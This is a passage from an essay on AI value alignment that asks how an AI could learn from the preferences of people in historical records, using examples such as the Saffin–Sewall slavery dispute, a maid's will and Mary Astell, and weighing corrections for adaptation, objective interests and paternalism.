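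Better records wouldn't solve the problem of people adapting to their circumstances. A tenant who resents his rent but is afraid to complain might reveal his resentment in a secret diary. But if he has stopped imagining a lower rent, the diary will show that he is content. An AI also can't assume that everyone who suffered had adapted. Owners often claimed that the people they enslaved were content, but the revolts show that many were not.

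### Correcting past values

One response is to ask what the labourer would have wanted if he had known more and lived in a fairer society. This makes it possible to learn from people of the past without copying their mistakes or the effects of their oppression. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper subtitled *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argues more broadly against following people's combined preferences, on the grounds that they often drive societies towards dysfunction and collapse. It proposes that AI systems should aim at competence within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which preferences should never override.

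Correcting only people's ignorance may achieve little. Gabriel, drawing on David Hume, notes that a fully informed and rational person could still want to harm others. Information seems to have changed little for Saffin, who responded to Sewall's printed arguments by defending slavery. An AI could try to discount Saffin's financial interest in keeping Adam. But Adam had an interest in the outcome too, so the AI would need a moral reason to treat one man's interest as a distortion and the other's as a legitimate claim.

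Gabriel says that designers would have to apply a "corrective lens" to the preferences they observed, so the method would no longer rely on observation alone. The limits in *Position* would not have been enough in 1700, because slavery was lawful in Massachusetts. Careful reflection does not guarantee better values either. Baum cites the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned his way to the view that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out.

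Another possible standard is people's objective interests, such as health, food, shelter, education and autonomy. Gabriel thinks there is fairly broad agreement about these. Designers would then use records mainly as evidence of how people's lives went, and people who could not write left more evidence of that than of what they wanted. A skeleton can show signs of childhood hunger even if the person never complained. But it can't show how much food a mother would have given up to keep her children near her, so designers who relied on it would have to make that trade-off for her.

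Correcting the wishes of people who left few records can also silence them again. Suppose the only surviving words of a maid who died in 1700 are a request to be buried beside her sister and a gift of her wages to the chapel. An AI might decide that a freer woman would have kept the wages, but it would then be overruling one of the two wishes she left.

Bengtson describes an account of paternalism by the philosopher Daniel Groll that explains the objection. Suppose a man needs surgery but doesn't want it. If his doctor treats his refusal as just one consideration among many about what is good for him, she disrespects his will even if she does as he asks, because his will should settle the matter. On this view, even an AI that gave the maid's wishes generous weight would be treating her wrongly if it allowed other considerations to outweigh them.

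Some people also ask for little because of what they believe. A rich woman who became a nun gave up comforts she had known, which is good evidence that she valued her vow of poverty. A labourer's daughter who never asked for those comforts may have been devout, resigned or both, and her silence doesn't show which.

Designers could avoid part of this conflict by respecting what people asked for without assuming that they wanted nothing more. An AI would respect the maid's request to be buried beside her sister. It would give little weight to the fact that she never asked for schooling, because she had no reason to think anyone would offer it. It could therefore conclude, without contradicting anything she said, that she might have welcomed schooling.

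This doesn't help when people approved of their own subordination. Mary Astell, an English philosopher who never married, wrote in *Some Reflections upon Marriage* (1700) that a woman who took a husband owed him obedience. In a preface added in 1706, she asked why, if all men are born free, all women are born slaves. An AI would have no basis in her writing for keeping only her protest and treating her acceptance of obedience as an adaptation to her time. She reached both conclusions after thinking about marriage more carefully than most people who left an opinion on it.
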